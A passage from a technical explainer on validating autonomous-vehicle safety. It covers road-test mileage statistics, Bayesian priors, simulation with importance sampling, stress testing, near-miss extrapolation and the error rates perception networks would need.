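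Restarting the mileage count from zero after every change is probably too strict. A correction to how the car pulls over for passengers may not affect its emergency braking, and most updates are meant to make the car safer. But to count old miles toward a new version, the company needs evidence other than those miles to show what the update could and could not affect. This is harder to show for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change millions of weights at once.

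### Can a large fleet do it faster?

The RAND report's figure of 400 years assumes a fleet of 100 cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply in the same mailing-list discussion, Jones (2025) calls the calculation "just silly" for that reason. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 mph, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

His arithmetic is right, and it also applies to the strictest target. A million such cars would cover 90 billion miles in about 14 years, while all the vehicles in the United States cover that distance in ten days.

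But Kalra and Paddock chose 100 cars because they were asking what a company could show before selling its cars to the public, and a fleet of 100 was larger than any known at the time. A company with a million cars on the road has already exposed the public to the risk it is trying to measure. Scanlon and colleagues also accept that on-road safety data come only after deployment, and that safety has to be estimated from other tests until enough miles accumulate.

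Over 90 billion miles of testing, about 990 people would die if the cars were only as safe as American drivers, 300 if they met the EU's indicative figure, and three if they just met Mobileye's target. Ruling out a bad fleet takes far less driving than confirming a very good one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have its first death after about 91 million miles on average, so the company would learn that it had missed the 1e-9 target long before the test was over.

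Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot programmes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Kalra and Groves' case for early deployment may justify such programmes, but accepting it means taking a risk before knowing how large it is.

In the mailing-list discussion that Jones joined, Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, defended the RAND approach on different grounds. He agreed that the assumption of unchanging software and roads is normally wrong, but argued that if a company's miles don't support its claim even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

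A larger fleet also makes a bad update more dangerous. The million cars in the example would drive 25 million miles a day. If an update made them ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill almost three people a day until someone noticed the problem. A company can limit the damage by sending each update to a few hundred cars first, but those cars collect miles as slowly as RAND's fleet of 100.

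## Can prior evidence or simulation shorten the test?

Prior evidence and simulation can both shorten the test, but not by enough to confirm a rate of 1e-9 per hour. An engineer with good reason to think a car is very safe may need only 69 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers, instead of RAND's 275 million. Simulation can cut the number of test runs by a factor of a thousand or more. But the engineer has to justify that prior confidence, and simulated crashes are informative only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

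### What a clean record adds by itself

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what to believe about a program that has run for a long time without failing. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate) and updates it with the test results. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that a program with n failure-free hours behind it will survive another s hours is:

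n ÷ (n + s)

After a billion hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another billion is only 50%.

In the imaginary fleet with 60 million flight hours, a failure condition at aviation's limit of 1e-9 per hour has a 94% chance of never happening. After 10,000 failure-free test hours, the formula gives only a one in 6,000 chance that the failure never happens in the fleet. Raising that chance to 94% would take almost a billion failure-free test hours. An assessor can therefore be confident after a test of practical length only if they were already confident before it started.

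Testing works better where the target is modest. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks that include statistical testing. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). By the rule of three, 3,000 demands without a failure would support that target.

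### The least favourable prior

Few assessors can justify a complete prior. They often pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on that choice. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the least confidence in the car.

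Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Their assessor makes two statements about the car's death rate per mile:

P(rate ≤ ε) = θ

P(rate ≥ p_l) = 1

The engineering goal, ε, is the rate the developers tried to achieve, and θ is the assessor's confidence before road testing that they achieved it. The floor, p_l, is the lowest rate current vehicles could reach with perfect driving software, since a tire can still burst on a motorway.

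Suppose the company wants to show that the rate is no higher than some limit p, and the car has driven n miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues proved that the least favourable prior then has only two possibilities. With probability θ, the car's rate is exactly ε, and with probability 1 − θ, it is just above p. A good car is then no better than the assessor hoped and a bad car is only slightly too dangerous, so a clean record does as little as possible to distinguish them. The confidence that the car meets the limit is:

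θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In their example, p is the human rate that RAND used, 1.09e-8 deaths per mile, and the engineering goal is a hundred times lower. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal. A car that does has a 99.3% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car just above the human rate has a 47% chance. After 69 million clean miles:

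0.9 × 0.993 ÷ (0.9 × 0.993 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 0.95

The next table solves the formula for other starting points. The rows for 10% and 90% are Zhao and colleagues' own results.

| Confidence in the engineering goal before testing | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |
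| RAND's method, which uses no prior | 275 million |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system meets the stricter goal needs about as many miles as RAND calculated, while one who starts out 95% confident needs none, because that is already enough confidence for the weaker claim.

With driving as the only evidence, reaching 90% confidence in the stricter goal of 1.09e-10 deaths per mile would take about 21 billion miles without a death. The 69-million-mile test is therefore valid only for an assessor who has other evidence as convincing as those miles would be. Zhao and colleagues also show that no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has not specified how likely rates below ε are.

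### After a death or a software update

A single death changes the result greatly. The least favourable prior now puts the good car at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 1e-15 per mile. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this is not a good car. With θ still at 90%, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to show that the car matches human drivers, compared with about 435 million by the ordinary Poisson calculation. Raising the floor to 1e-12 would reduce the distance to 0.9 billion miles. An assessor therefore needs good evidence for the floor, even though its value seemed unimportant before the death.

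The method can also carry evidence over from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor again started with 90% confidence in it. The new version's test depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did not make the car more dangerous:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
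| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 4 million miles a week, a doubt of one in a hundred requires about five weeks of driving, and a doubt of one in five requires ten months. With the larger doubt, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering goal and has only an indirect argument for the new one. A company could start afresh with the new version, but would then have to justify 90% confidence in that version directly.

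### Where the confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the record of earlier, similar systems. If developers built and checked ten of them in the same way, and nine proved free of dangerous faults after long use, then 90% would be a reasonable starting probability that a new one is free of such faults too. No such record exists for driverless cars, because a company would have to drive each system for billions of miles to find out whether it met a goal of 1e-10.

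For conventional software, engineers can add evidence from design reviews and proofs. Zhao, Robu and colleagues write in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that nobody can yet prove a learned driving system's design correct. They suggest basing the prior on a separate safety monitor that stops the car when it detects danger and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

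Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, 2022) are less hopeful about monitors in ordinary traffic. A lidar that triggers the brakes when a fixed obstacle gets too close is simple, but many traffic hazards are hard to detect, and braking doesn't resolve all of them. A monitor's effectiveness also depends on the car's driving system, since different systems get into different kinds of dangerous situations.

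They also give two examples of misplaced confidence in expensive, carefully checked software. Early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

### Letting a fleet grow on its own record

Bishop and colleagues ask how far a fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds some accepted level, instead of asking the broader question of what the car's long-run death rate is. They call this distance the confidence horizon. If the fleet reaches it without a mishap, the longer record supports a further period of driving, a process they call bootstrapping.

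In the simplest version, the assessor begins with some probability that the driving system has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose this is 90%, and the fleet has driven a million miles without a mishap. The company wants to drive another five million. The least favourable possibility is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up soon. Here that is a fault that causes a mishap once in 2.7 million miles. It would have a 69% chance of staying hidden for the first million miles and an 84% chance of appearing in the next five million:

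0.1 × 0.69 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) = 0.071 (chance that the fault exists, given the clean record)

0.071 × 0.84 = 0.06 (chance of a mishap in the next five million miles)

The company can be at least 94% confident of five million more miles without a mishap, whatever the fault's true rate. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence it takes to reach 95%:

| Further driving, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior probability of no dangerous faults |
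|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Reaching 95% confidence in a modest extension of the record requires much less than 95% prior confidence. For an extension of a hundred times the record, almost all the confidence has to come from before the test, as Littlewood and Strigini found.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, a horizon of five times the past mileage lasts only 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already been driving. For a fleet that has been driving for five years, that is about 7.2 more years. If the company then doubled production, the horizon would last only 5.8 years. A regulator could use these calculations to limit how fast a company adds cars.

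The method suits machines that work in controlled places, such as a driverless mine truck that may never have a mishap in its working life. It can also guide the first months of a robotaxi trial, when the assessor only needs to believe that the mishap rate is too low to matter over a short period. In one example, a company runs one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third.

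This approach stops working for a large fleet on public roads, because a single mishap proves the system has faults and confidence falls to zero. Even a fleet that exactly meets the EU's indicative figure of 1e-7 deaths per hour would have a death about every 17 months if it drove 4 million miles a week. The approach also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same, or that the company can show that any changes made the cars safer. A clean record over a limited period never establishes a long-run rate of 1e-9.

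### Making simulated crashes common

A simulator can cover far more miles than a test fleet. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, when its cars had driven about 20 million on real roads. But if simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, nearly all the computing time goes to driving in which nothing happens.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects the result. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the steps. Testers work out how often each situation occurs in real traffic, choose a more dangerous mix, simulate the car in situations drawn from that mix and record the crashes. They then multiply each crash by a weight, which is the situation's real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

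Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 100,000 short drives, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true crash rate is one per million drives, so it would take about 50 million ordinary simulations to see 50 crashes. If the testers make the sharp cut-in happen in half of all simulations, each crash has a weight of:

0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002

In 1,000 simulations, about 500 include the cut-in and 50 end in a crash. The estimated rate is:

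50 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000 = 1e-6 per drive

The testers get the right answer with 50,000 times fewer runs.

The method is less reliable when testers are wrong about which drives are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes once in every million ordinary drives, for a reason nobody suspected, which raises the true rate to 2e-6. The test includes only 500 ordinary drives, so 1,999 times out of 2,000 it will miss the second kind of crash and give 1e-6. Otherwise, one such crash with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to about 2e-3, a thousand times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every single test gives half the true rate. If the testers left out ordinary drives, even the average would be wrong.

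Early uses involved one manoeuvre at a time. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) describes earlier work on lane changes that was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulating natural traffic. A longer drive among many cars is harder to test because it involves too many combinations of manoeuvres for testers to choose a good mix by hand.

### Training the other cars to be dangerous

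In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the mix. Their simulated traffic follows patterns from recordings of human drivers. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby car will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The other cars keep driving naturally, and the testers weight each crash as in the cut-in example.

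Reinforcement learning trains a network by rewarding good outcomes. It usually fails here because crashes are so rare that the network almost never gets a useful signal. Feng and colleagues removed the moments when no action by the other cars would much affect the risk of a crash, and joined up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Their network learned to cause crashes, while an ordinary one trained on the full data learned nothing useful.

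They counted how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

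On the simulated highway, the car crashed about once in 310 runs in the trained traffic and once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed.

The track results are less impressive than they look. A real Lincoln drove around the tracks, but the other vehicles were virtual, and the Lincoln received their positions by radio. The test therefore measured how it planned and drove, not whether its sensors and networks could detect another vehicle. The team also used simplified models of human driving to save effort.

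Feng and colleagues also report that the network underestimated the crash rate when it gathered training data using its own current strategy, because the data left out some dangerous moves and the crashes they would have caused. The team found the error by comparing the estimate with results from 234 million simulations of natural traffic. That check isn't available at much lower crash rates. At 60 mph, a rate of 1e-9 per hour is about four crashes in a trillion 400-metre runs. Estimating it to the same precision in natural traffic would take about seven trillion runs, or more than three billion with a speed-up of 2,100.

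### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing also uses reinforcement learning, but to find failures instead of measuring how often they occur. The search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It gets a higher reward for causing a failure, and a higher one still if the disturbances are likely in real life. A crash that needs two separate one-in-100 events therefore brings a higher reward than one that needs three, because a chance of one in 10,000 is greater than one in a million.

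Engineers first used adaptive stress testing on aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of prototypes of ACAS X, a system the FAA was developing to replace TCAS. ACAS X warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The algorithm searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions. It also searched for cases where ACAS X did worse than TCAS, and the team passed the results to the developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It used a deep neural network to guide the search, which found failures with higher probability and needed less computing.

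The result is a list of failures that engineers can study and fix, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Even if the most likely crash has a probability of 1e-12 per drive, a car could still crash once in a million drives, because there could be a million other ways to crash that are about as likely. A search that finds no failures may also have missed some. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, says that stress tests and estimates of failure probability "do not produce guarantees about system performance", because they don't cover every scenario.

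### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and testers can record them on the road without relying on a simulator. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the largest observed values to estimate the chance of even larger ones, such as a flood higher than any on record. Applied to driving, it uses the closest near misses to estimate how often crashes will occur.

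Suppose testers record every occasion when a car comes within one second of a collision. Let y be how far the gap falls below one second, so that a crash means y = 1. For many kinds of data, the fraction of near misses that go at least that far approximately follows this formula:

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far below one second a typical near miss goes, and the shape ξ describes how quickly extreme cases die out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Suppose there is one near miss in every 100 hours of driving and σ is 0.1 seconds:

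| Shape ξ | Estimated crashes per hour |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 9.5e-9 |
| 0 | 4.5e-7 |
| 0.05 | 3.0e-6 |
| 0.10 | 9.8e-6 |

With 400 near misses, which would take about 1.2 million miles to collect, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05. If the best estimate of ξ is zero, lowering it by one standard error makes the estimated crash rate almost 50 times lower, and raising it by one standard error makes the rate almost 7 times higher. Making the standard error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many miles. Near misses can therefore give an early indication of ordinary crash rates, but they can't distinguish a rate of 1e-9 from 1e-7 after a short test.

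More data on close calls won't help predict crashes that happen without them. A car that brakes late will have many close calls before it hits someone, but a car whose network fails to recognise a person lying in the road may drive perfectly until it encounters someone lying there.

### Can anyone check the simulator?

Like a road test, a simulation has to match the conditions of later use. Littlewood points out that engineers can't use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, so anyone relying on a simulation has to show that its traffic is close enough to real traffic.

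In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) report one of the most direct checks so far of simulated crashes against real ones. They simulated human drivers on the streets of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The mix of crash types was also close to that in Ann Arbor police records.

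They then used importance sampling to test Autoware, a free, open-source driving system. It crashed about 3,000 times per million miles, a thousand times the human rate. The tests revealed a bug that made the car freeze in a roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular position, and the developers fixed it. Because the crash rate was so high, estimating it took only about 3,500 laps. Those laps still took 936 hours on several cloud servers, because the simulator had to run the complete driving software. Billions of runs would be impractical at that speed.

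The match with real crash data is good evidence that the simulator is about right for ordinary crashes in daylight and fair weather at up to 30 mph. Fatal crashes are about 300 times rarer than the crashes Liu and colleagues counted, and Mobileye's target is about 90,000 times rarer. A simulator could match the total number of crashes and still be badly wrong about the fatal ones. Even if it is accurate for human drivers, it might not be for a camera network, since a person and a network can respond differently to the same imperfect image.

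Engineers can check a prediction of 1e-9 in parts. Suppose the simulator predicts that a certain hazard occurs once in 10,000 hours and that the car fails to handle it once in 100,000 times:

1e-4 per hour × 1e-5 = 1e-9 per hour

A fleet would meet the hazard about 100 times in a million hours, or 30 million miles, which is enough to check the hazard's frequency to within about 20%. By the rule of three, checking the failure rate per encounter would take 300,000 staged encounters without a failure. That is a lot for a test track, but far less testing than 3 billion hours on the road.

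Such checks only cover hazards included in the simulator. If the simulated death rate is 1e-10 per hour and the simulator omits a hazard that kills once in 100 million hours, the true rate is about 1e-8, a hundred times higher. Showing that all the omitted hazards together cause less than one death in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of real driving without such a death, which is the test that simulation was supposed to replace. A company can look for omissions by predicting crash and near-miss rates for a new city before its cars arrive, then comparing the predictions with what happens. A wrong prediction would expose a fault in the simulator, but accurate predictions would support it only for events that happen often enough to measure their rate.

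Doubt about the simulator also limits its use as prior evidence. If an assessor thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the simulator leaves out something deadly, another billion simulated miles won't remove that doubt, and starting with much more than 90% confidence would be hard to justify. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car meets a goal of 1e-10 deaths per hour. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, showing that the car meets Mobileye's goal of 1e-9 would then take 830 million hours without a death instead of 3 billion. That is still 25 billion miles, or about 120 years at 4 million miles a week.

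## What error rate would a perception network need?

To meet Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours, a car's perception network could miss the hazard in at most about one of every 100 million dangerous situations. To match human drivers, it could miss about one in 300,000. Both figures rest on rough assumptions about how often dangerous situations arise and how often a missed hazard kills someone. Both are still far easier to meet than a target set per camera image, which would allow only one error in 108 trillion images.

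A perception network turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of what is around the car. It needs its own target because a death rate per hour applies to the whole car, while engineers test a network on images or situations.

### Errors per image

Butler and Finelli's paper on flight software includes a formula for the conversion. Suppose a program receives K inputs an hour for t hours, and each input has the same small chance p of causing a failure. To keep the chance of any failure down to P, the program needs:

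p = −ln(1 − P) ÷ (K × t)

When P is tiny, −ln(1 − P) is almost exactly P. In Butler and Finelli's example, P is 1e-9 for a ten-hour flight and the computer receives ten inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour:

1e-9 ÷ (36,000 × 10) = 2.78e-15 per input

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. At aviation's limit of 1e-9 for a single hour, the result is:

1e-9 ÷ 108,000 = 9.3e-15 per frame

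No perception network comes close to that error rate, and none needs to, because the formula counts every wrong output as a failure of the whole system. Under that assumption, a detector that got one frame in 100 wrong would cause a system failure about every three seconds.

Most perception errors do no harm. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on recorded drives and calculated how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that seemed to call for hard braking were not even in the car's path.

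Tracking software compensates for many of the rest, because it keeps track of objects detected a moment ago. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses cause a crash. *The missing link* (2021) analyses the same scenario at 40 km/h, where the detector has at most 55 frames. If it misses the vehicle in 10% of frames, independently, the chance of 14 or more misses is about 8e-4. If it misses 1% of frames, the chance drops to 3e-16.

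The second result is too optimistic, because misses are not independent. A vehicle that looks unusual in one frame still looks unusual in the next. Kaul and colleagues found a case in which a detector missed the car directly ahead for 38 consecutive labelled frames, or 19 seconds. That detector found 60% of cars overall, so if its misses were independent, the chance of 38 in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion. (It may have detected the car but placed it slightly wrong, since the scoring counts anything more than two metres off as a miss.) If one stopped vehicle in 100,000 has an appearance that the network never recognises, the chance of a crash is about 1e-5, however well the network does on ordinary vehicles.

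Counting frames can also make a detector look worse than it is. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, tested one that relied on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In 1.4 hours of recordings, they found three misses that could have caused serious injury, lasting 17 frames in total. Such a miss matters only when the car is close enough behind a slower or braking vehicle, which is about 20% of the time on German motorways. Treating each frame as a separate error, they estimated a serious collision every 0.4 hours. Counting three misses instead of 17 changes the estimate to one every 2.3 hours. Both rates are far worse than that of human drivers, who have one serious motorway accident in about 130,000 hours, but this was a single academic detector and the calculation assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

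### Errors per dangerous situation

A better unit is the safety-critical encounter, a situation in which a wrong perception or decision could cause harm. The death rate from missed hazards is then:

deaths per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a lasting miss × chance that the miss kills someone

A lasting miss is one that continues until it is too late to brake normally. Suppose a car in a city has ten encounters an hour, and one lasting miss in 100 kills someone. The other 99 end with a dented bumper, an injury, or a pedestrian jumping out of the way. To meet Mobileye's target, the chance of a lasting miss can be no more than:

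1e-9 ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 1e-8

Nobody has measured these two inputs well, but their product can be used to check whether they are reasonable. It implies that a car that missed every hazard would cause 0.1 deaths per hour, or one every ten hours. That is at least believable, since a car driving blind through a city would probably hit something within minutes.

A much stricter figure comes from *Autonomous Vehicles* (Lala, 2021), slides for a working group on dependable computing at IFIP, an international federation of computing societies. Lala started from 5.5e-7 deaths per hour for human drivers and assumed ten safety-critical decisions an hour in good conditions and 100 in difficult ones, such as city traffic at night. Just to match human drivers, a system could make no more than 5.5e-8 errors per decision in good conditions and 5.5e-9, or one error in 180 million decisions, in difficult ones.

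The next table applies both sets of assumptions to three targets, using the 2025 American death rate instead of Lala's.

| Assumptions | Encounters per hour | Chance that a miss kills | To match human drivers (3.3e-7) | To meet the EU's indicative figure (1e-7) | To meet Mobileye's target (1e-9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City example | 10 | 1% | 3.3e-6 | 1e-6 | 1e-8 |
| Lala, good conditions | 10 | 100% | 3.3e-8 | 1e-8 | 1e-10 |
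| Lala, difficult conditions | 100 | 100% | 3.3e-9 | 1e-9 | 1e-11 |

Lala's division implies that every wrong decision kills someone, so a car that got every decision wrong in difficult conditions would kill 100 people an hour. That is implausible, so the requirement is probably too strict. Lala also thinks drivers in bad conditions actually make a critical decision every few seconds. Counting these extra decisions would tighten the requirement only if they were as dangerous as the rest, which is unlikely.

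The table also assigns the whole allowance to perception, though bad planning or broken hardware will cause some deaths. If perception gets half the allowance, every figure in the last three columns halves.

Motorway data give another estimate. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, used drone recordings of German traffic and counted a hazard whenever a car could reach the vehicle ahead within five seconds under pessimistic assumptions about braking and acceleration. They found 197.4 hazards an hour, or one every 18 seconds. If the network overlooks one hazard in 10,000, their model gives almost a 2% chance of a severe accident in 9,100 hours. The simple formula agrees, using the lowest accident probabilities they tried, which together come to about 1.1e-4 per overlooked hazard:

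197.4 × 1e-4 × 1.1e-4 = 2.2e-6 per hour

2.2e-6 × 9,100 hours = 2%

That is one severe accident in about 460,000 hours, better than the one in 100,000 that the paper takes as the human rate. To reach 1e-9 per hour, the network could overlook at most about one hazard in 22 million. This limit is looser than the one in the city example, despite 20 times as many encounters, because most of these hazards are mild and the network usually notices them a second or so late. But Popov and colleagues chose the accident probabilities themselves. They gave a long miss the same chance of causing an accident as a short one, which is why they found that the length of a miss hardly affects safety.

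The model also shows that good perception achieves little by itself. If the car sees every hazard but still has an accident in one of every million, the accident rate is about 2e-4 per hour, almost a hundred times the rate from overlooked hazards.

### Scores on public benchmarks

Researchers compare detectors on public recordings in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. A detector attaches a confidence to every box it reports. With a low confidence threshold, it finds more of the real objects but also reports more that don't exist. The usual score, average precision, summarises this trade-off, and a perfect detector scores 100.

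Waymo researchers Fu, Zou and colleagues (2026) report one of the best recent results in *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection*. They gave their detector a three-dimensional reconstruction of the empty street, which makes it easier to detect objects that are not part of it. On nuScenes, another widely used benchmark, *PointLAM* (2026) reports results for a detector that uses only lidar points.

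| Benchmark | Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Dataset, easier objects | MAD (2025) | 86.0 |
| Waymo Open Dataset, easier objects | Fu and colleagues (2026) | 87.2 |
| Waymo Open Dataset, including harder objects | MAD (2025) | 81.8 |
| Waymo Open Dataset, including harder objects | Fu and colleagues (2026) | 83.0 |
| nuScenes | PointLAM (2026) | 68.8 |

A detector's score falls for false alarms and slightly inaccurate boxes as well as for missed objects, so a score of 87.2 does not mean that it misses 12.8% of objects. On the Waymo data, a reported vehicle counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, measured as the volume the boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Most boxes that fail this test have errors too small to matter to a driver. The nuScenes score is lower partly because it averages over ten kinds of object and four limits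 on how far off a box may be, the strictest being half a metre.

The scores also leave out much of what matters for safety. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) adds that common metrics treat each frame separately, so a detector that misses 20 different cars for one frame each can get the same score as one that misses a single car for 20 frames. The scores also ignore how long the detector takes. The research version of Fu and colleagues' detector took 452 milliseconds to produce a result, and a car at 30 mph travels six metres in that time.

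False alarms matter, because a network could avoid every miss by reporting obstacles everywhere. In one of Kaul and colleagues' recordings, a detector reported a nonexistent vehicle about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, long enough to justify slowing down by 16 mph. But misses are more dangerous. Oboril and colleagues calculate that a false alarm on a motorway is likely to injure someone seriously only if it causes hard braking for more than a second with another car close behind.

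Even a perfect score on the nuScenes validation set would prove little about a network's error rate. The set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). That is only 50 minutes of driving, although it includes about 122,000 labelled objects. At ten encounters an hour, the set would contain about eight encounters, and handling all eight correctly would show only that the network misses fewer than about a third of encounters.

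Production cars combine several sensors and follow objects over time, so they should miss an object for a sustained period far less often than a benchmark detector misses a box, but the benchmarks can't show how much less often. Lala considers a miss rate of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 excellent for most machine-learning systems. Even one in 10,000 is 10,000 times too high for Mobileye's target in the city example, and about 30 times too high to match human drivers.

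### Why a bigger test set is not enough

By the rule of three, showing that a network's miss rate is below 1e-8 takes 300 million independent encounters without a miss. A fleet averaging 30 mph and ten encounters an hour would reach that number in 900 million miles, a hundredth of the distance needed for a test that counts deaths. Waymo's fleet could drive that far in a little over four years. The shorter test depends on someone recognising every encounter and every miss.

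Testers who don't trust themselves to pick out the encounters have to check ordinary driving too. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*, refused to skip uneventful images because some fatal crashes of cars on autopilot began in scenes that people would have considered harmless. Even if the testers need only one image for every ten metres driven, showing that perception is good enough for a car ten times as safe as German drivers would take:

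250 million km per fatal accident ÷ 10 m = 25 billion images

25 billion × 3 (rule of three) × 10 (safer than humans) × 2 (half the risk for perception) = 1.5 trillion images

At their lowest estimate of €0.775 per image, labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. With less favourable assumptions, the number of images rises to 23,000 trillion.

The labels also have to be more accurate than the network. If annotators make one mistake in every 10,000 encounters, a test with 300 million encounters would have 30,000 wrong labels, while a network exactly at the limit would have three lasting misses. Reviewers could recheck every case where the label and the network disagree, but they wouldn't catch cases where the annotator and the network both missed the same person. If the 30,000 mistakes are all overlooked people, and the network also misses just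 one in 1,000 of them, 30 misses would go uncounted, ten times the number allowed. Automatic labelling is cheaper, and Fu and colleagues used it for 100 million training sequences, but a labelling program may well make the same mistakes as the network.

Test sets, road tests and simulators give no evidence about hazards they leave out. If one encounter in 10,000 involves something absent from the test, such as an overturned trailer, and the network misses 1% of those, these misses add 1e-6 to the miss rate, a hundred times the whole allowance. Even ordinary driving data is hard to collect in the right proportions. Oboril and colleagues found that the mix of speeds in their motorway data still changed noticeably with each file they added.

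Machine-learning theory has another approach, the generalisation bound, which limits a network's error on new examples using its record on the training data. Suppose the network's weights take up b bits, so that training chooses among 2^b possible networks. A network with a miss rate of m has a chance of about e^(−mn) of getting n independent examples right by luck. The chance that any network that bad does so is at most 2^b times as large. Setting this to 5% gives:

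2^b × e^(−mn) = 0.05

n = (0.69b + 3.0) ÷ m

The 3.0 is the same as in the rule of three, and the 0.69b accounts for choosing the network after seeing the examples. A fairly small network might have 10 million weights of 8 bits each, so b is 80 million. If it got a billion training examples right, the bound would guarantee only that its miss rate is below 5.5%. Guaranteeing 1e-8 would take 5.5 quadrillion examples, or 69 trillion if engineers could compress the network to a million bits. As with a test set, the guarantee holds only if conditions on the road resemble the data.

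### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois ask how wrong the network can be before the controller, the software that steers and brakes, does something dangerous. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If it is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit.

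A perception contract is a range of outputs that is wide enough to include everything the network produces in given conditions, and narrow enough for engineers to prove that the controller stays safe. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If the controller keeps the car within 0.4 metres of where the network puts the centre of the lane, the network can be off by up to 0.5 metres:

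0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 metres

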